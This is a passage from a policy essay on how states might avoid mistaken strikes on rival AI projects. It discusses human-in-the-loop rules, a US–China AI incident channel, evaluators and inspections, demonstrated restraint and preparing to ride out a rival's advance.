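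If the rival really is close, the delay from these checks helps it. A government can save time by taking some steps in parallel, for example restricting exports while the reviewer reads the evidence. But if a jump takes only two weeks, most of these checks won't finish in time. The government would then have to strike on weak evidence or rely on its ability to cope with the rival's success.

### No automatic response

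Under a rule against automatic responses, someone with the authority to refuse must decide whether to attack. No computer program or standing order can start an attack just because an indicator has crossed a threshold. The rule mainly protects against false alarms from faulty sensors and software. It slows the response and may make the threat less frightening, because the rival can hope that the leader will hesitate. It also doesn't help when the leader believes a mistaken estimate, and it would not have prevented any of the attacks on Vemork, because people approved them all.

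The United States and China have come close to adopting this rule. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese version is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands.

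Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A missile strike on a data center would surely count as a major operation, but a cyberattack by AI agents might not.

Governments may have secret rules for deciding on such attacks, but their public commitments are thin:

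| Safeguard | Public commitments on AI by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent confirmation | None known |
| Outside review | None known, though CAISI tests Chinese models that anyone can obtain |
| Asking the rival | The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel |
| Reversible steps first | None known. Washington restricts chip exports but has not promised to try this before force |
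| No automatic response | A US–China understanding, in Bessent's account |

### The US–China incident channel

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the two countries' first dialogue on AI in September 2026. It was part of trade talks in New York, according to a statement by China's Commerce Ministry carried by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed this the next day in nearly the same words. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

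*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ slightly. The White House called the continuing talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese statement used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". Neither passage defines an incident or specifies who would answer a message. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

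In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could reduce errors even if neither side shared its results, because each would better understand what the other's published scores meant.

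It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. If that conversation counts as the exchange, it happened on time, but Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, still described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. It quotes Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, as saying that the two countries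 should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline, a teletype link for written messages, in 1963, after messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying toward the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. The Soviets might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

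The hotline let leaders explain an incident quickly, but it gave the other side no way to verify the explanation. Johnson at least knew what his own aircraft were doing, whereas a leader asked about an AI intrusion might not know whose agents were responsible. In 1971 the superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An equally clear rule for AI would be harder to write, because break-ins to computer networks are common and most do not matter.

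A deceiver could use the AI channel to stall for time or present an attack as an accident. The recipient can reduce this danger by investigating the claims in a message and asking for details such as network addresses and access logs. This would be easier if both engineers and diplomats staffed the channel.

### Evaluators, disclosure and inspections

States could also make their AI projects easier for rivals to judge correctly. One way is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they can see unreleased models and how much of the research is done by AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his own company to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. These company promises would reassure Beijing only if it saw the evaluators' findings and trusted them. The evaluators might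 be unsure themselves, as METR was about GPT-5.6 Sol.

States could also disclose large training runs in advance, with their dates, size and general purpose. A rival that noticed a surge in power use would then have an explanation for it, as long as the notice reached the right people. Norway gave notice of its research rocket in 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. A disclosure rule would usually cover only runs above a certain size, and that threshold would soon be out of date as algorithms became more efficient. The rule would also miss a jump in capability that came from thousands of small experiments.

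Inspections could change a decision to strike. Suppose a state thinks there is a 14 percent chance that a project is dangerous, and its strike threshold is 10 percent. Inspectors would raise the alarm at 70 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 5 percent, and the state should hold off. If they raise the alarm, it rises to about 53 percent. (These figures are invented, and inspectors can visit only the sites they know about.)

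Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so compulsory inspections are probably a long way off.

Evaluators and inspectors could also help a rival steal from a project or sabotage it. Satellites can already locate a large data center, but an inspector might learn which part of the cooling system to attack. Algorithms and model weights would be worth far more to a thief. States could start with facts that help a rival judge a project but not copy it, such as the total computation used. Evaluators could answer a short list of agreed questions without sharing their notes. A suspicious rival would learn less this way, but still more than from satellite pictures.

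### Demonstrated restraint

A state can also try to make a rival's mistakes less dangerous without correcting them. Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint, by which they mean choosing not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy.

An invented example shows how American restraint could prevent a strike based on a faulty report. A rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 30 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplying these gives a 6 percent chance of being destroyed. If a faulty report then convinces the rival that the United States is certain to get the advantage, its estimate doubles to 12 percent. But if American restraint had already lowered the chance of such an attack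 from 30 to 15 percent in the rival's view, the same report would raise the estimate only from 3 to 6 percent. A rival that would strike at 10 percent would therefore strike in the first case but not in the second, even though it misjudged American progress equally in both.

The hard part is getting the rival to believe in the restraint. Patell and Guest discuss two main methods:

- Costly signals make aggression more expensive or show that a state is willing to pay for peace. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation.
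- Foreclosure guarantees would make aggression very difficult or impossible. They would be more convincing than a promise, but some of Patell and Guest's more ambitious ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

Patell and Guest concede that American voters might not punish a president who broke such a promise, especially if the country seemed to gain. But the measures might not have to be permanent, because a rival that expected to catch up eventually would need reassurance only until then. Patell and Guest also answer the complaint that restraint is a concession to adversaries. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war, because that was in its own interest.

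Mazarr suggests a different promise, with the United States and China each formally committing not to attack the other's AI projects. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and sees the commitments as a base for further measures. Such a promise would have little effect on a government that thought its survival was at stake, but in calmer times it might discourage agencies from preparing attacks.

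### Riding out a rival's advance

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advance in AI, so that it would have less need to strike. They call this strategy AGI Rideout, and it draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. A country whose forces can do this does not have to launch them on an ambiguous warning. AGI Rideout does not depend on the United States winning the AI race or on anyone slowing down.

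The preparations would help with both kinds of error. If the United States overestimated China, it would have spent money on defenses it did not need, which is much better than starting a war. If it underestimated China, the defenses would already be in place, whereas outside review and inspections can do little about a project nobody has noticed.

The strategy could still fail against a superintelligence as powerful as some strategists fear, and it's difficult to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented. But a strike might fail too. In the starting case of the threshold model, the state would lose 20 units if a rival succeeded, and a strike had an even chance of preventing that. Preparations that halved the loss would save as much, on average, as the strike. They would also raise the strike threshold from 10 to 20 percent. The state would have to pay for them every year, though, even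 if no rival ever came close.
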